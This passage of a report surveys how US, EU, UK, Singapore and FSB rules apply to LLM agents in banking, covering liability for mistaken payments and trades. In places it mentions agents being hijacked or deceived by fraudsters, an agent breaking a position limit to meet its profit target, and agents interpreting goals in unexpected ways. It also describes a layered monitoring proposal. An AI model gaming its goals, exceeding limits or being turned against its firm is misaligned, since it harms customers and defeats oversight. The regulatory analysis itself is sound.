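Despite the exclusion, supervisors can still criticise a bank for running agents carelessly. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026), even for models the guidance covers, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They will criticise a bank when weak risk management leads to unsafe or unsound practices or breaks the law. Examiners can apply the same test to an agent, but banks have no description of the testing that would satisfy examiners.

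### Three EU laws

Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer automatically decides things such as whether to place an order, when, or at what price, with little or no human involvement. The definition depends on what the software does, so it covers an LLM agent that sends its own orders. It may also cover the news agent from the start of this report, which proposes a trade for a human to approve, because the detailed rules count automated decisions made in generating an order as algorithmic trading.

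A firm that trades this way must notify its regulator, test the algorithm before using it or substantially updating it, and set limits on order price, size and number. It must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and have a kill switch that can cancel all its open orders at once. The testing rule is harder to follow with a bought model, because the supplier could change the model without notice and the firm would then be trading with an algorithm it has never tested.

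The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most EU financial firms since January 2025. It covers failures of computer systems, whether or not they involve AI. A firm must send its regulator a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours and a final one within a month.

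The hijacking of a payment agent fits DORA's definition of an incident fairly well, because an attacker has compromised the security of a system. The definition fits less well when an agent breaks a position limit to meet its profit target, because the firm's systems are working normally and nobody has attacked them. The firm may have to report the broken limit under trading rules instead.

DORA also requires firms to have contracts that let them audit important technology suppliers, and to plan how they would leave those suppliers. European supervisors directly oversee the suppliers they consider critical to the financial system. Their first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly sells language models.

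The AI Act has a limited effect on financial agents. Its strictest duties for users of AI apply to "high-risk" systems, which in finance are mainly those that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The Act exempts fraud detection from the credit category, and its high-risk list does not include trading or anti-money-laundering monitoring.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. From then, a bank that uses an agent to assess loan applicants will have to assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used. Other parts of the Act already apply. It has banned some uses of AI since February 2025, and suppliers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025. Since August 2026, chatbots have generally had to tell people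 that they are talking to AI.

### Personal accountability in the UK and guidelines in Singapore

The UK relies more on personal responsibility. Under its Senior Managers Regime, a named executive answers for each important part of a bank's business. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban an executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. An agent cannot hold such a role, so the executive in charge of payments remains responsible for payments that an agent sends.

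It is unclear which steps count as reasonable when the executive cannot inspect the model. Records of tests, limits and responses to alerts would help the executive's defence. An executive who relied only on the supplier's assurances about security would have a weaker defence.

In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover agents. MAS would ask every financial institution to keep an inventory of its AI, assess each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it, and match its controls to the result. A research agent would need lighter controls than a payment agent built on the same model. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider how well an institution follows them when it assesses the institution's risk.

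### The FSB's 12 practices

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. The first column of the table gives the 12 practices as DIGIT lists them, and the second gives an invented example of each for a bank's refund agent.

| Practice | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides whether agents may issue refunds at all |
| Governance and accountability | A named manager answers for the agent |
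| AI risk management | The bank keeps a record of the agent, its tools and its known risks |
| Organisational adaptability | Staff training changes as agents gain new abilities |
| Risk assessment | The bank estimates what a hijacked agent could cost, before launch and regularly afterwards |
| Technology selection | The bank checks whether a simple rule could do the job |
| Data governance | The bank keeps the payment records the agent reads accurate and secure |
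| Explainability and transparency | Staff can trace the steps that led to a refund |
| Performance management | Tests check the agent's steps as well as the final refund |
| Human oversight | A person approves refunds above a set amount |
| Cyber and ICT security | Security staff try to hijack the agent |
| Third-party risk management | The bank has a plan in case the supplier withdraws the model |

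All 12 practices are voluntary, and the FSB's decisions are not binding. The June draft called them a "menu" that firms should adapt to their size and to the risk of each use. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's analysis, still expects them to influence supervisors. An examiner with no national guidance on agents could easily use the FSB's list to decide what to ask.

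The final version is stricter about agents than the June draft, in which the FSB listed human approval of high-risk actions among the steps institutions take. In October, the FSB recommended that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and called for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, as The Express Tribune reports. It also warned that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", which comes close to describing specification gaming.

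That warning replaced the advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". JPMorgan Chase had objected to the phrase in its response to the draft, and wanted firms to be able to establish who configured, approved or supervised an agent, and why the agent acted as it did. Knowing this is more useful for assigning responsibility, because a bank can't discipline an agent as it would an employee and has to find a person or company to answer for it.

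IOSCO, the securities regulators' body, published a toolkit for supervisors in May 2026. It places no legal duties on firms, though it may affect what examiners ask them.

### Pressure on regulators to do more

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach, which it said exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted stress tests based on AI-driven market shocks. It also asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need.

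In April the Bank replied that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system. That does not fully answer the committee, which was worried about being unprepared, because a stress test is most useful before the danger arrives. The Bank's simulated market of LLM agents, described earlier, partly addresses the concern, but it will study how agents behave, not whether particular banks could survive the result.

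In April, the US banking agencies said they would ask for information on generative and agentic AI. House Democrats sent the SEC a letter in June. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the agencies' request as planned. The agencies asked banks questions in October, but the questions do not create duties or set a standard for a good answer.

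State officials are pushing harder than federal agencies. In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. Pape (2026) contrasts them with the federal agencies, whose guidance left out AI agents throughout the year.

### Are the existing rules enough?

Industry bodies argue that technology-neutral rules already cover agents. A bank must repay a wrong payment and a broker must block an obviously mistaken order, whether the cause was a person, a formula or an LLM. Rules written for a particular technology can become outdated quickly. In 2023, the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate certain conflicts of interest in their use of software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, after firms objected that it was broad enough to cover ordinary tools such as spreadsheets.

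This argument is strongest where a rule specifies a result. The market access rule, for example, requires a limit on order size whether or not an LLM places the order. The argument is weaker where a rule requires "reasonable" supervision, because firms and regulators have little experience judging what is reasonable for an agent. The FSB's draft described assessing agents' performance as "a live area of research".

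Critics see gaps within firms as well as in the law. Certavixx Technologies, which responded to the FSB's draft, argues that agents may be too complex for a bank's list of models but belong to no other department. It says the security team checks the connections and the purchasing team checks the supplier, but nobody is responsible for what the whole system is allowed to decide and do. It proposes that banks assess the entire system, not just the model. A bank can do this without a new law, but the US decision to exclude agents from model-risk guidance gives it less reason to.

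The larger gap is that each rule described above applies to one firm at a time, while a crash or tacit collusion can result from many agents across firms that each obey the rules.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd propose four layers of oversight in *The Agentic Regulator*. In the first, software alongside each model monitors and can restrict it. In the second, the firm combines the monitoring data from all its models and enforces its own policies. In the third, regulators' own agents look for dangerous patterns across the sector. In the fourth, independent auditors check that the other layers work.

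If an agent started placing and canceling large orders in a way that resembles spoofing, the first layer could block it within seconds. If three firms' agents each carried out only part of the pattern, all three firms might miss it, but the regulator's layer could detect it. An auditor might later find that one firm had set its monitor to ignore cancellations.

The scheme is still a proposal. Its third layer would be the hardest to build because regulators would need prompt data from many firms, in a common format and with customers' details protected. The first two layers are easier to justify now, since they resemble the safeguards that banks and insurers have already proposed.

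### One mistaken payment

Suppose a customer asks the agent in her bank's app to pay a plumber's $1,200 invoice. The agent misreads the amount and sends $12,000. The bank runs the agent on a model from another company.

The customer's first claim is against the bank. In the United States, Regulation E covers most electronic payments from consumers' accounts and treats an incorrect transfer as an error that the bank must correct. The customer generally must report the error within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. Businesses have less protection because Regulation E does not cover their accounts. EU and UK law also makes banks liable for payments that they execute incorrectly.

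The bank might reply that she approved the payment. That argument is reasonable if the app displayed "$12,000" and she tapped "confirm", but weak if it displayed only "Pay plumber?". The bank therefore needs to record exactly what the customer saw as well as what the agent did.

A company is unlikely to escape liability by blaming its AI agent. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision concerned about C$800 and does not bind courts elsewhere, but they would probably reject the same defence from a bank.

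After repaying the customer, the bank can try to recover the extra $10,800 from the plumber. The law generally requires people to return money they received by mistake. But the bank has to find the plumber, who may have spent the money or gone bankrupt.

The bank could also claim against the model supplier, but this would probably be difficult. Suppliers commonly agree to provide access to a model, not correct answers, and often cap damages at the fees paid over the previous year. Suppose the agent repeats an error on many invoices and the bank cannot recover $240,000 from the recipients. If the cap is $60,000, the bank loses at least $180,000 even if it wins its claim against the supplier.

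The bank may share the blame. It chose the prompt and the tools, and a simple check of the payment against the invoice would have caught the error. The FSB suggests that institutions negotiate warranties (promises about a product) and indemnities (promises to cover certain losses). A large bank may obtain them, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, property damage and data loss but not purely financial losses, so they will not help here. In 2025, the European Commission also withdrew a proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case.

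Insurance may not fill the gap either. American Banker cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that standard policies leave significant gaps and that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is so large partly because there were few such lawsuits in 2021.

### When the customer brings the agent

The answer changes if the customer gives her own agent her bank password and that agent sends the $12,000. Regulation E sharply limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised payments. But a payment is generally not "unauthorised" if the customer gave the sender access to the account, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting payments from that sender. The rule was designed for cases such as a customer lending her bank card to a relative who then withdraws too much. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out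 AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, argues that sharing a password with an agent therefore shifts liability to the customer.

The exception may not cover agents, because it refers to a "person" to whom the customer gave access. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool, in which case she made the payment herself, or it could treat the company behind the agent as the person. Either reading could leave her with the loss. She might then have a claim against the company, subject to its terms.

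Banks have tried to settle who is liable through their contracts. Wells Fargo updated its terms in November to tell customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). US law limits such terms because consumers cannot waive the protections behind Regulation E. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, as PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

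Other banks block or restrict customers' agents. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, and Bank of America is limiting their access until it has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). JPMorgan Chase also said it would block them. These banks have a commercial motive too. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest, which would benefit customers but raise banks' costs.

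Liability is hard to settle partly because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). One response is for the customer to digitally sign a mandate, such as "pay this plumber up to $1,200", so that the payment system could reject anything larger. Stephen T, an individual who responded to the FSB's draft, points to systems of this kind from Google and Mastercard. A mandate would have stopped the $12,000 payment and would help settle disputes about whether an agent exceeded the customer's instructions. It would not help if the plumber were a fraudster who asked for $1,200.

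RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* examines who should bear the loss when a criminal tricks an agent. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters deceive into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Those rules assume that the fraudster deceived the consumer, so a bank could argue that they do not apply if the fraudster deceived only the agent. Refusing reimbursement would be harsh on a customer who was not careless, but if banks always had to cover the losses caused by badly designed agents, the agents' developers would have little reason to improve them.

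The EU could address the problem in its new Payment Services Regulation, which reached final political agreement in April 2026, according to Foveal Risk Advisory. But the agreed text was largely negotiated before customers' agents became common. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are looking at banks' liability policies for agents. For now, who is liable may depend on the country, the type of payment and the wording of the bank's terms.

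### Mistaken trades

A firm whose agent makes a bad trade usually has no customer protection law to rely on. It has to keep the trade unless the exchange cancels it or a court finds the contract invalid.

A Singapore case shows how hard the second route can be. In 2017, a fault on the crypto exchange Quoine led a trading firm's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the firm sued. In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled for the firm. It held that when programs trade with each other, courts should consider what the programmers knew or believed, and the firm's programmer had not known that the other side would make this mistake.

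That test works for a program that follows fixed rules, because its programmer chose the price at which it would sell. An LLM agent may choose a price that nobody at the firm considered. If the agent also wrote in its reasoning that the other side had obviously made an error, a court would have to decide whether the firm knew this too. Until a court decides such a case, a trading firm cannot be sure it may keep the profit when its agent exploits somebody else's mistake. Intent to manipulate a market is similarly difficult to prove.
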